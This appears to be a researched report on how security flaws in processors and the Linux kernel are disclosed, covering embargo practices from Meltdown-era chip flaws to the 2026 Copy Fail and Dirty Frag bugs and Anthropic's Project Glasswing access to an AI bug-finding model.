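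Senators disagreed about whether to change the law. Maggie Hassan wanted Congress to consider ways to require the federal government's equipment suppliers to report vulnerabilities promptly to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). Thune hoped companies would improve without a mandate. Manion also preferred voluntary notice and said he was "stumped" about why it hadn't happened this time. Arm had already begun to change its practice by briefing the department on the fourth variant before publication. Hassan's proposal would have fixed the problem that angered the senators most, but it would have helped FreeBSD and DigitalOcean only if the department had passed the warning on.

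## Later processor flaws and the Linux kernel's rules for hardware embargoes

Researchers kept finding flaws in speculative execution after January 2018, and each time the chip makers had to decide whom to warn. Over the next 16 months Intel treated Linux developers and FreeBSD much better, but apparently still told OpenBSD nothing. The table covers four of these flaws. Some entries rest on indirect evidence, such as a project having a fix ready on the day of publication.

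| Flaw | Made public | Had early notice | Had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre variant 4 | May 2018 | Arm's affected partners, the US government, Linux developers | Unclear |
| LazyFP | 13 June 2018 | Intel and the finders; others unclear | OpenBSD, apparently DragonFly BSD |
| L1TF, or Foreshadow | 14 August 2018 | Linux developers, Red Hat, large cloud companies, FreeBSD | OpenBSD |
| MDS, or ZombieLoad | 14 May 2019 | Linux developers, probably FreeBSD and NetBSD | Probably OpenBSD |

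In variant 4, a processor reads a memory location before an earlier write to it has finished, so it briefly uses an old value that the program should no longer see. Besides Arm's staged warnings to its partners, the main evidence about advance notice comes from Gleixner, who listed variant 4 with L1TF and MDS as cases of "working together" and "almost business as usual".

### How LazyFP came out two months early

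LazyFP exposed the processor's floating-point registers, which hold numbers a program is working on and sometimes its encryption keys. To save time when switching between programs, some operating systems left the old program's values in place until the new program needed the registers. On affected Intel processors, the new program could speculatively read the old values and recover them through the cache. The remedy was to replace the values at every switch. Newer Linux kernels were safe because they already did this for other reasons, but FreeBSD, Windows and the Xen hypervisor were affected, according to Cyberus Technology's *Intel LazyFP vulnerability*. Thomas Prescher of Cyberus and Julian Stecklina of Amazon found the flaw.

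The embargo was due to last until August. Dillon (2018) wrote in *Security updates to master and release* that rumours had circulated for about a month by the time Theo de Raadt discussed the flaw at BSDCan, a BSD conference, in June. Colin Percival, the former FreeBSD security officer, then wrote a working exploit in a couple of hours, according to isopenbsdsecu.re. Intel lifted the embargo on 13 June. DragonFly released its fixes that day, and FreeBSD published *Lazy FPU State Restore Information Disclosure* (2018) eight days later.

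Percival believed that somebody had leaked the flaw to de Raadt, and criticised him for going public. De Raadt denied any leak. In a message reproduced in Firmware Security's *On Intel not talking to OpenBSD about recent FPU vuln* (2018), he said that the project had guessed Intel's mistake, and that Intel hadn't answered OpenBSD's emails asking to be included. The two accounts differ little, since a rumour can tell a good programmer where to look.

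OpenBSD had asked for notice, so Intel can't have left it out by oversight. Intel had reasons to be wary of OpenBSD, but excluding it didn't keep the flaw secret. De Raadt knew enough to fix the flaw and hadn't promised anyone he would wait. If Intel had offered him notice in return for that promise, he might have kept quiet until August, though he had objected to much shorter embargoes.

### L1TF and MDS

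L1TF occurs when a program uses a memory address that the operating system has marked as absent. Some Intel processors speculatively checked their fastest cache anyway, which could reveal data belonging to the kernel or to another virtual machine. Tyson (2018), in *Intel releases updates for 'Foreshadow' CPU flaws*, reported that Intel had known about the flaw for months and had worked with companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Red Hat's *RAPID RESPONSE* (2018) describes work with a cross-industry group.

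Gleixner thought an embargo could work only if whoever controlled it told developers in time, with "all cards on the table", and didn't restrict who could talk to whom. Intel had met neither condition for Spectre but roughly met both for L1TF. Gleixner wrote in reply to Lutomirski that this time Intel told the Linux developers "halfways early" and let all the parties involved talk to one another. The developers still had some trouble getting Greg Kroah-Hartman admitted. They also had to set up their own encrypted mailing list, and they couldn't use their usual automated tests on secret code.

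Other developers were less satisfied. Jiri Kosina of SUSE, who started the discussion that Lutomirski joined, said that working this way wouldn't be sustainable if it happened again. In the same discussion, Kroah-Hartman said that kernel 4.4, which the project still maintained, lacked a complete L1TF fix for machines hosting virtual machines. He called the work "just too horrible" and said all the major hosting services had moved to newer versions. SUSE had made a fix for its own version of 4.4 and offered it for others to copy. A small host still using the standard 4.4 kernel therefore remained exposed, even though the disclosure had gone fairly well.

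FreeBSD's treatment improved the most. Its Meltdown fix had taken 70 days, but it had L1TF fixes in its development branch on the day of publication and in its releases by 02:30 UTC the next morning. In *L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF) Kernel Information Disclosure* (2018), FreeBSD's security team thanked Intel for disclosing the flaw. L1TF needed a smaller repair than Meltdown, so advance notice doesn't fully explain the faster fix. But FreeBSD was no bigger or richer than it had been in January, which suggests that Intel could have told it about Meltdown earlier too.

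OpenBSD added its L1TF mitigations nine days after publication, basing them on those of other systems, according to isopenbsdsecu.re's *L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), aka Foreshadow*. It did not fix two releases that it still supported. Tom's Hardware reported that this was because of the amount of work, and that Intel had given OpenBSD little help. De Raadt told users of those releases to switch off hyper-threading, which lets two programs share one processor core.

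The same pattern recurred with MDS, which lets a program infer leftover data from a processor's internal buffers. FreeBSD's *Microarchitectural Data Sampling (MDS)* (2019) records the first fixes at 17:04 UTC on the day of publication, and NetBSD (2019) dated its update the same day. FreeBSD had to reissue one patch the next day because it crashed some 32-bit machines. Phoronix's *The BSDs Get Promptly Mitigated For The MDS Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* contrasted the prompt fixes with the frustration over Meltdown and Spectre.

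An OpenBSD developer wrote a mitigation three days after the flaws were published, according to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Microarchitectural Data Sampling, aka Fallout, RIDL and Zombieload*. OpenBSD (2019) released a patch for its current version on 29 May, 15 days after publication. Its users were less exposed in the meantime because OpenBSD had already disabled hyper-threading by default. Still, if three days were enough to write the code, a week or two of notice would have covered most of the delay.

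### A memorandum instead of a contract

Kernel developers' better treatment over the L1TF flaw had depended on Intel's goodwill, so they wanted written rules. Dave Hansen, a kernel developer at Intel, told the others in September 2018 that the people who control embargoes respect documented processes, but that the same advice from him was just "one person's opinion".

Non-disclosure agreements were the main obstacle. Companies' lawyers relied on them, but the kernel community isn't a legal body and can't sign one. A developer may be bound by an employer's agreement, but can't sign another as a kernel developer. This made it "painful" to bring in experts, Gleixner told a conference in 2019, when he presented the replacement. The Linux kernel's *Embargoed hardware issues* sets it out in these steps:

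1. The chip maker or researcher emails a hardware security team, separate from the team for software flaws, which usually publishes fixes within days. The hardware team has three named officers: Linus Torvalds, Kroah-Hartman and Gleixner.
2. The officers open an encrypted mailing list for that flaw alone. They name the developers whose expertise the fix needs, and confirm that each will follow the rules.
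3. The chip maker explains the flaw in detail. It should also list everyone else it has told or plans to tell, so that the developers can talk to other companies and ask for their experts.
4. The developers write and review patches on the list, much as they would in public, and keep them in a private code repository. They can't discuss the flaw elsewhere or test patches on their employers' shared machines.
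5. If they need another expert, they ask that person's employer when it is on the chip maker's list. Otherwise they inform the chip maker, which has five working days to raise a compelling objection. Silence counts as consent.
6. The parties agree on a date and publish the fixes to everyone at once.

The memorandum of understanding enforces the embargo through exclusion instead of the threat of a lawsuit. Anyone who breaks the embargo immediately loses access to the current case and all future ones, which the document calls "a highly effective deterrent in our community". This is probably true for developers who expect to work on the next flaw, but the penalty matters less to someone about to leave the field.

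Each subscriber to the encrypted list uses their own key, so the software has to decrypt every message and encrypt it again for each person. Gleixner tried an existing program, but it failed on three emails in ten, so he wrote his own. His program handled more than 3,500 incoming messages in its first 18 months.

These rules would have prevented much of what went wrong in 2017. With a shared list, Intel couldn't have kept the kernel developers at Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical apart, and if it refused an expert, it would have had to give a reason within a week. Choosing individuals by what they know also leaves less room for favouritism than choosing companies, because an expert's employer gains nothing from the list itself.

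### Whom the process leaves out

The rules apply only once somebody contacts the team. A chip maker can still wait six months before telling the Linux developers, whose only remedy is to complain afterwards. Kroah-Hartman said in *Spectre, Meltdown, Forshadow, and Linux* (October 2018) that Intel was working with "some developers". A year later, Gleixner reported that all the major players had accepted the process.

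It gives distributions no early notice either. Some people had evidently expected it to, because in October 2023 Cook submitted a change to the rules, *Documentation*, complaining of "a repeated misunderstanding" about the list's purpose. Under the new wording, there was no pre-notification and the list existed only to develop fixes. Kroah-Hartman accepted the change, saying it matched what new members were already told.

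This treats Debian and Red Hat equally with respect to the list, but a chip maker can still brief Red Hat under a separate agreement. Debian is better connected than it was in 2017, since one of its developers is among the "ambassadors" who explain the process to their organisations. However, ambassadors learn of a particular flaw only if the people handling it ask for help.

The BSD projects have no ambassador, and the process has no step for adding another operating system. Linux developers can see from the chip maker's list that FreeBSD or OpenBSD is missing and point this out, as Microsoft apparently did for Linux in 2017, but the chip maker decides whether to add it. Hosting companies that only install fixes are in the same position.

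### LeftoverLocals

A coordinator without customers to protect can start from the list of manufacturers instead. CERT/CC did this for LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics processors that researchers at the security company Trail of Bits made public in January 2024 after an embargo of about four months. Affected processors didn't clear a small, fast area of memory between programs, so one program could use fewer than ten lines of code to read what another had left there. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) describe how they recovered enough data from an AMD card to reconstruct another user's conversation with a language model.

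The researchers and CERT/CC contacted all seven major makers of graphics processors: AMD, Apple, Arm, Imagination, Intel, NVIDIA and Qualcomm. Imagination released a fix to its customers in December, before publication. Qualcomm had a patch for some devices, and NVIDIA and Arm confirmed that their devices weren't affected. Apple didn't answer until 13 January, despite several attempts to reach it, and had fixed only some of its products. AMD was still considering mitigations at the start of February. Intel never replied. The two Intel processors the researchers tested seemed safe.

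Wide notice therefore didn't produce equal protection. But Apple had been offered the same warning as its competitors, so owners of unpatched MacBooks could blame it in a way that FreeBSD's users couldn't fairly blame FreeBSD in January 2018. The case was also easier than Meltdown in one respect, because there were only seven manufacturers to contact and each could work on its own fix, so CERT/CC didn't have to choose among dozens of operating systems and hosting companies.

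### Who had notice in 2026

Xen gives advance notice to some of the companies that the Linux process leaves out. Under its *Security policy*, the Xen Project warns "significant distributors and operators" through a predisclosure list, so that they can prepare patched software. It normally takes one working week to write an advisory for the list, then waits two more working weeks before publishing it.

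Xen Project's *Arm* (2026), an advisory published on 9 June 2026, describes a flaw in certain Arm processor designs. When an operating system or hypervisor withdraws access to a piece of memory, it tells every processor core to discard the old permission. On the affected designs, that instruction can finish while another core's write is still under way, which may defeat the barriers between programs or virtual machines. The advisory is marked as version 2, "Public release", so the first version almost certainly went to Xen's predisclosure list, whose members would have had about two weeks' notice under the usual timetable. The flaw's CVE number dates from 2025, which suggests that Arm or another insider knew about it at least five months before publication.

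Even two weeks can be very useful, because members can sometimes protect their customers before publication. For another flaw, in January 2026, the Xen Project let members install the patches during the embargo, even on public systems running strangers' virtual machines, but not give the patched software to anyone outside the list, so other Xen users had to wait. The rule is public, though, so a hosting company can find out that the list exists and ask to join. No small host could do that with Intel's list in 2017.

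A host's chance of an early warning therefore depends partly on which hypervisor it uses. In 2018, DigitalOcean and Linode were using KVM, which is part of the Linux kernel. A company that runs KVM gets no early notice through the kernel's hardware process, however many customers it has, so it must rely on the chip maker to warn it directly.

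## Copy Fail and Dirty Frag: a rule of warning no distribution early

The Linux kernel's process for hardware flaws can bring in a distribution's developers when a fix needs their help, but its process for ordinary software flaws gives distributions no early notice. The kernel security team gets a flaw fixed, the fix comes out among hundreds of others, and Debian, Red Hat and other distributions have to spot it themselves. This policy avoids warning one distribution before another. But in the spring of 2026 two flaws, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, became public before many distributions could protect their users, and some distribution developers blamed the policy.

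### The linux-distros list

Distributions have their own early-warning channel, the linux-distros list, which the kernel team doesn't control. Alexander Peslyak, better known as Solar Designer, runs it at Openwall, an open-source security project.

Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out who may join. A distribution must have users outside its own organisation and a public record, at least a year long, of releasing security fixes within 10 days of publication. Openwall reasons that users of a slow distribution would gain little from the extra time. A distribution that only rebuilds another one must show that membership would help it release fixes sooner. Someone already on the list, or a long-standing participant in the public oss-security list, must vouch for the applicant's representative. Applications are open to public discussion.

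Most of these criteria concern the ability to fix flaws, so they don't count as favouritism under the test. The vouching requirement favours applicants who already know someone who can vouch for them, though the public discussion makes an unfair refusal easier to notice. A hosting company that runs Linux but doesn't distribute it can't join, however many customers it has.

The linux-distros list accepts embargoes of up to 14 days, and Openwall prefers less than 7. Members may use the time only to prepare fixes for their own users. They can't give those fixes to customers early, and they can protect their own essential infrastructure early only in rare, extreme cases. The Xen Project has sometimes allowed more, letting members install patches on public systems during an embargo.

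Qualys' *Multiple vulnerabilities in AppArmor* (2026) describes how linux-distros members used one such period to review and test patches and prepare their kernel updates. AppArmor is a part of the kernel that restricts what each program may do. Qualys worked on the flaws for several months with developers at Canonical, including AppArmor's maintainer, before telling the kernel security team and then, on 26 February, linux-distros. A problem with one patch then delayed publication, and Openwall's statistics put the embargo at 14.15 days, a few hours over the limit. Qualys apologised and called the list "clearly beneficial", but said it would stop using it for kernel flaws because the list and the kernel team had "very different policies".

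The main conflict is over when the embargo starts. The list's embargo runs from the first message it receives, whether or not a fix exists, while the kernel team's runs from the moment a fix is ready. If a finder told both on the same day and the fix took 20 days, the list's rules would require publication six days before anyone had a fix. The Linux kernel documentation therefore tells finders not to contact linux-distros until the maintainers of the affected code have accepted a fix. This avoids the conflict, but the finder then has to know to warn the list separately and remember to do it.

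### Why the kernel team warns nobody

In 2023 the kernel developer Vegard Nossum suggested that the security team run its own list for distributions. Greg Kroah-Hartman objected that either some countries would consider such a list illegal or it would have to admit every major Linux user, including government agencies around the world (Edge, 2023, *Kernel security reporting for distributions*). In a comment on the article, a SUSE employee said his company had briefly considered running an alternative list and found it "next to impossible" for an international company.

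The question came up again on 1 May 2026, two days after Copy Fail became public. In *CVE-2026-31431*, Solar Designer (2026) asked the kernel team to warn linux-distros about a week before disclosure when it knew that a flaw would attract wide attention. Kroah-Hartman refused in the same thread (Greg KH, 2026). He wrote that his team isn't allowed to warn anybody in advance, because it would then "have to tell everyone about everything". He said this was the only policy that "all the legal/governmental agencies" had accepted.

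Kroah-Hartman named no agency or law, so outsiders can't check this claim. The SUSE comment gives it some support, since SUSE wanted early notice and still saw the same obstacle. But linux-distros has been giving selective notice for well over a decade, which he called "amazing" in 2023. He also has a reason besides the law. In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (Greg KH, 2026), he wrote that he didn't want anyone to contact linux-distros, because it "only causes more problems than it is worth", so he would probably refuse to give early notice even if the lawyers allowed it.

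Kroah-Hartman also sees announcements as somebody else's job. The team finds the right developer and gets the flaw fixed, and once the fix reaches Linus Torvalds's version of the kernel, "our role is over", he wrote. He said the team had worked this way for almost all of the time since 2005.

### Copy Fail: 28 days between fix and warning

Copy Fail is a Linux flaw that lets anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it. The flaw affected most distributions released since 2017 and was most dangerous where strangers share a machine, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). The security company Theori found it with its AI tool, Xint, and reported it to the kernel team on 23 March 2026. The fix became public on 1 April. Theori announced the flaw and released a working exploit on 29 April. UCLA's notice of 30 April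 already mentioned reports of attacks, and on 1 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its catalogue of exploited flaws.

For those 28 days anyone could read the fix, but little indicated that it was urgent. The developers described the fix in their note as removing needless complexity, and the CVE entry repeated the note. On 25 April the kernel's CVE team gave the flaw a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. Solar Designer counted 168 CVEs that the team had scored that day, some as high as 9.8, and called the result "usual noise, with little signal in there".

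The security team had received much better information. In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, Sam James (2026), a developer of the Gentoo distribution, quotes Theori's Brian Pak as saying that the company's report included a fully working exploit. James asked, "Is the kernel honestly proud of how this went?" Kroah-Hartman replied that he didn't remember what the report contained, because hundreds or thousands of others had arrived since. He added that the security and CVE teams are separate groups of volunteers who don't coordinate.

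Theori could have written to linux-distros itself. Pak said Theori had learned only afterwards that the kernel team doesn't pass such details on. A member of Debian's security team, corsac, suggested that the researchers may have thought telling the kernel team was enough. If so, Theori overlooked the distributions, which the kernel team had left out on principle.

### What the distributions had on 29 April

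CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* says that the major affected distributions had issued patches before Theori's announcement. The distributions' records contradict this.

Ubuntu's newest release, 26.04, wasn't affected. For older releases, Ubuntu had published a mitigation by 30 April, an update that switched off the vulnerable part of the kernel, according to Stanescu's *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026). Canonical's *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026) shows that the company brought forward its next round of kernel updates because of Copy Fail and started it on 3 May. Some of the repaired kernels came only with Ubuntu's *USN-8277-1* (2026), dated 19 May, 20 days after Copy Fail was published.

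Debian's security team "discovered the thing like everyone else", corsac wrote, and would have liked a warning, partly so it could help adapt the fix to the older kernel in Debian's stable release. Debian's *CVE-2026-31431* lists security updates for its stable releases but gives no dates. Nestor (2026) reported in *Copy Fail Linux Kernel Vulnerability Now Patched in Debian, Ubuntu, and Others* that Debian had patched the flaw by 3 May. *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) says Red Hat "expedited the release of fixes", which also suggests that the company had no fixes ready.

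CyberScoop was therefore wrong about older Ubuntu releases, and almost certainly about Debian's stable release and Red Hat. It may have confused the distributions' fixes with the kernel project's, which had been public for four weeks.

A week's notice through linux-distros would have helped only partly. Ubuntu's mitigation took a day at most, so it could have been ready on 29 April, but some of the repaired kernels took more than two weeks and would probably still have been late.

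### Dirty Frag: an embargo on code anyone could read

The independent researcher Hyunwoo Kim read about Copy Fail and went looking for similar flaws. He found two that together also give an ordinary user full control, and called the pair Dirty Frag. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), he reported them privately to the kernel developers on 29–30 April. He also sent patches to the public mailing list for the kernel's networking code. A fix for one of the flaws entered the public code on 5 May. Two days later Kim sent the details and an exploit to linux-distros, under an embargo until 12 May.

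That same day, 7 May, an outsider published an exploit for the flaw that developers had already fixed. Kim then consulted the distributions and, at their request, published everything. The second flaw had no fix in the kernel, and Help Net Security listed Red Hat Enterprise Linux, Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora among the distributions without fixes for their users. Users could switch off the affected parts of the kernel, but doing so disabled a common way of encrypting network traffic. On 8 May Microsoft reported limited attacks that might have involved either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026).

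Nobody on the list had leaked. The outsider, who uses the name SiCk, said in a message quoted in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (James, 2026) that the security developer Brad Spengler had publicly compared the new fix to the one for Copy Fail. SiCk then read the fix and worked out an exploit from it, without knowing that an embargo existed. "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into", SiCk told iTnews (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*), adding that no AI was used to find the flaw.

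Outsiders reading the public code therefore had at least a two-day head start on the distributions' security staff. Openwall normally treats a flaw as public once its fix is public, but it makes an exception for flaws that the kernel team is handling. This exception only works if outsiders don't recognise the fix. As far as anyone knows, none recognised the Copy Fail fix for four weeks, but the Dirty Frag fix went unrecognised for only two days because Copy Fail had shown people what to look for.

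The fix of 5 May came quickly but accidentally opened another flaw, which remained for about nine days, according to a message from Kim quoted in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (Schaumann, 2026). Anyone who installed the fix right away was exposed to the new flaw. Testing by linux-distros members might have caught the mistake, but developers had already been able to review the patch in public and had missed it.

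### The advice to follow stable kernels

Emily Shepherd, another participant in the mailing-list discussion, complained that the kernel's disclosure process was "opaque and seemingly hostile" and left coordination to the finder. Kroah-Hartman answered, "Hostile to whom? Distros that do not follow the stable kernel releases?"

The kernel project maintains several older versions of Linux, called stable kernels, and regularly adds fixes to them. Companies such as Red Hat and SUSE keep their own versions and choose which fixes to add. Kroah-Hartman thinks choosing among fixes is a mistake, because nobody can reliably tell which ones matter for security. In 2023 he cited two years of Google data showing that the stable releases had fixed 99% of known security issues before anyone knew about them. He argued that an early-warning list would help only a small group of "very well financed companies"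 that chose to keep their own versions. Jiri Kosina of SUSE replied that those companies' customers pay for many of the engineers who write the kernel.

The 99% figure is a good argument for taking every update, and no warning list could cover as many flaws. But it doesn't answer the complaint about Copy Fail, because Debian already follows the stable kernels. Kroah-Hartman praised its developers in 2023 for doing an "awesome job" of this, and they were still unprepared. Corsac wanted to help adapt the fix, which suggests that it hadn't yet reached the older stable kernel that Debian uses. Artem Tashkinov argues in *Zack's Kernel News* (Brown, 2026) that the stable release system itself "fractures" in emergencies like these.

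### Who still has an advantage

The rule of warning no distribution early clearly doesn't count as favouritism under the test, because the kernel team would treat a stranger the same way it treats Red Hat, but the rule still leaves some people better off than others.

Users of the newest kernels do best, as Ubuntu 26.04's users did. Developers who maintain the faulty code learn of flaws early, and some of them work for distributions. Canonical knew about the AppArmor flaws months before Red Hat or Debian because it employs AppArmor's maintainer. Telling maintainers early is justified because somebody has to write the fix, and there is no evidence that they tip off their employers about other flaws. An affected company can also ask the kernel team to delay a fix, but only if it already knows about the flaw.

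The policy also lets the finder choose whom to warn. No kernel rule would have stopped Theori from telling only its customers about Copy Fail, though nothing suggests that it did. Finally, silence helps skilled attackers, who need to recognise only one important fix, while a distribution has to assess all of them.

The kernel's policy treats distributions alike by giving none of them early warning. This is fairer to them than Intel's private list in 2017, but no fairer than linux-distros, where the criteria are public and a volunteer project can qualify on its record. The lack of warning also puts the distributions' users at risk.

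### One day's notice

Solar Designer's plea persuaded Qualys to try the list again. The next kernel flaw it found, CVE-2026-46333, was an error in how the kernel decides whether one program may inspect another. Qualys reported it to the kernel team on 11 May. Torvalds published the fix three days later, and Qualys alerted linux-distros the same day. It alerted the public on 15 May but held back its full advisory until 20 May. By then, Qualys wrote, most distributions had updated their kernels.

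| Flaw, in 2026 | Fix public | linux-distros told | Full details public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppArmor flaws | 12 March | 26 February | After 12 March |
| Copy Fail | 1 April | Not before publication | 29 April |
| Dirty Frag | 5 May, for one of two flaws | 7 May | 7 May |
| CVE-2026-46333 | 14 May | 14 May | 20 May |

Since the fix was already public, the warning was useful mainly for identifying it, out of hundreds, as urgent. List members learned this only a day before everyone else, so small hosts and distributions outside the list lost little. The risk is that attackers also learned from the public alert which fix to study, and SiCk had needed at most two days to turn a fix into an exploit. One success, described by the company that arranged it, doesn't show how often defenders would patch before attackers had a working exploit.

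### AI-found flaws lose their embargo

While the distributions were asking for more notice, kernel developers were concluding that AI had made secrecy less useful. Jeremy Stanley, of the Open Infrastructure Foundation, wrote in a message archived by Openwall that he was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaws found with a language model, and to give up on embargoes for them. The kernel developer Willy Tarreau replied that he was increasingly doing this already.

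Greg Dahlman, quoted by iTnews, pointed out that AI companies take far longer than 14 days to train a model, so discussing an embargoed flaw with one is unlikely to reveal it to other users. He thought the real problem was that AI had made flaws much easier to find but not equally easier to fix, which shorter embargoes wouldn't change. He was right about training, but two people can still find the same flaw separately by giving the same model the same code.

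If outsiders have an even chance of finding a flaw within a week, and the rate is constant, the flaw has a 25% chance of staying secret for 14 days and a 91% chance of staying secret for one day. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that frequent rediscovery is a reason to shorten embargoes but doesn't rule out a day's warning. Copy Fail also suggests that attackers don't always find flaws as quickly as defenders do. An AI tool found it in March, yet the known reports of attacks followed Theori's announcement. Earlier attacks could have gone unnoticed, however, because they may leave no trace on disk.

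On 6 May Torvalds proposed on the kernel mailing list that any security bug found by AI be treated as public. On 12 May the kernel's documentation maintainer accepted Tarreau's changes, which included requirements for AI-assisted reports, and Torvalds's rule soon became part of the documentation. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* quotes him as calling private handling of AI-found bugs "a waste of time for everybody involved". By 20 May Alan Coopersmith of Oracle had listed the maintainers of three widely used DNS servers, BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, as apparently agreeing.

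The kernel project rewrote its instructions again in November 2026. For a flaw found with AI, the finder now publicly posts the fix and a description that leaves out how to exploit the flaw, and privately sends the maintainers the full report and any code that triggers it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, quotes the reasoning that secrecy "would protect nobody" and that an embargo would be "needless". Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, reports that public fixes also go through automated tests that private ones skip. For other flaws, the usual limit on secrecy is still 7 days.

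Neither Pogorelec nor Rudra reports any new arrangement for warning distributions. The November rules would have made little difference to Copy Fail, whose fix was public for four weeks while the exploit stayed private. The distributions needed someone to tell them which fix was urgent, and they still depend on the finder for that.

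## Project Glasswing and OpenAI's trusted access: who got AI bug-finding first

With Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, whoever found the flaw decided whether to warn the distributions. In April 2026 Anthropic became the finder of thousands of flaws at once, and it also controlled the model that had found them, Claude Mythos Preview. This general-purpose model was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that Anthropic decided not to release it to the public. Instead, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model for defence.

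### Who could use the model

Anthropic's launch statement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 12 participants. They are Anthropic itself, the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, but Anthropic didn't name them. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks.

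Anthropic's main reason was to give defenders time to repair the most important software. It expected similar models to spread before long, possibly to people who wouldn't use them safely. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), adds that no company, including Anthropic, had strong enough safeguards to release such a model safely.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It also gave $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security efforts, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In August it added a $35 million fund for open-source developers, again in credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Credits pay only for Anthropic's own models, so only the $4 million in donations could pay people to write patches.

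On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including companies in power, water, health care, communications and hardware. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic also gave a more exact criterion than in April, saying that a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Potential harm to users is a fair basis for choosing members, but Anthropic made the estimates itself and published neither the figures nor the new members' names.

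### Rationing a model and rationing knowledge

The Meltdown insiders shared only knowledge of the flaw, whereas Glasswing limits both who can use the model and who learns about the flaws it finds. The two groups can differ.

OpenBSD wasn't among the named partners, but Anthropic scanned its code and found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash an OpenBSD machine by connecting to it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) traced the fix to a patch of 25 March, 13 days before Anthropic described the flaw publicly. OpenBSD's Meltdown fix had come 57 days after Meltdown was made public. A project can therefore manage without access to the model if someone with access checks its code and reports flaws promptly.

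Withholding the model mainly hurts organisations whose code no insider has a reason to scan, such as a small company that writes its own software. Anyone who ships or runs a flawed component is worse off if they aren't told about the flaw, whatever tools they have.

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that most of these were still undisclosed. Much of this secrecy was ordinary coordinated disclosure, because most partners had found hundreds of flaws in their own software and needed time to fix them. Shared components are a harder case, because a partner that finds a flaw in a library could repair its own copy and tell nobody.

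Confidentiality terms in the partners' contracts at first made this worse. Anthropic began loosening them in mid-May, according to *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026). A spokesperson said there had never been "a specific Glasswing NDA", and that partners had asked for the protections because they worried about becoming targets. Partners could now share findings with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure practices.

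Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* presents the change as a response to criticism that smaller organisations were exposed. It quotes Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, who wrote in a letter sent on 18 May that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others". Anthropic had started telling partners about the new terms the week before, so the letter can't have caused the change, though earlier criticism may have.

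The new terms let partners share but don't require them to. A partner can still warn a company it knows and leave out one it doesn't know, as somebody apparently did with Heartbleed.

### How Anthropic reports flaws in other people's software

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. Its process has five steps:

1. Claude models search a project's code and produce a list of possible flaws.
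2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce each flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. If the flaw is real and nobody has fixed it, the maintainers get a private report, marked as AI-found, with a suggested patch where possible.
4. The maintainers write and release a fix.
5. Anthropic publishes the details once the fix has been out for a while or the deadline passes.

Anthropic sends some reports directly, without the outside review, for instance when maintainers ask for them. These may include false alarms.

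Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 90-day disclosure deadline for flaws reported before the end of 2026. From 1 January 2027, the deadline drops to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is 7 days. When maintainers don't answer within 15 days, Anthropic takes the report to an outside coordinator and still publishes on schedule.

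The policy makes some allowance for small projects. Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. Maintainers evidently needed this, because some had asked it in the spring to slow down. The new deadlines will put pressure on them again, since fewer reports may arrive at once but maintainers will have less time to fix each one. Thirty days is also less generous than Anthropic's figures suggest. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average covers only finished repairs and so leaves out the slow ones. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then.

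People who needed the findings had to look for them. Coopersmith (2026) told distribution developers on the public oss-security list about Anthropic's disclosure dashboard in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message he posted the day after the dashboard appeared. At that point Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects. By 2 November the totals were 5,087 flaws and 680 projects, according to the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

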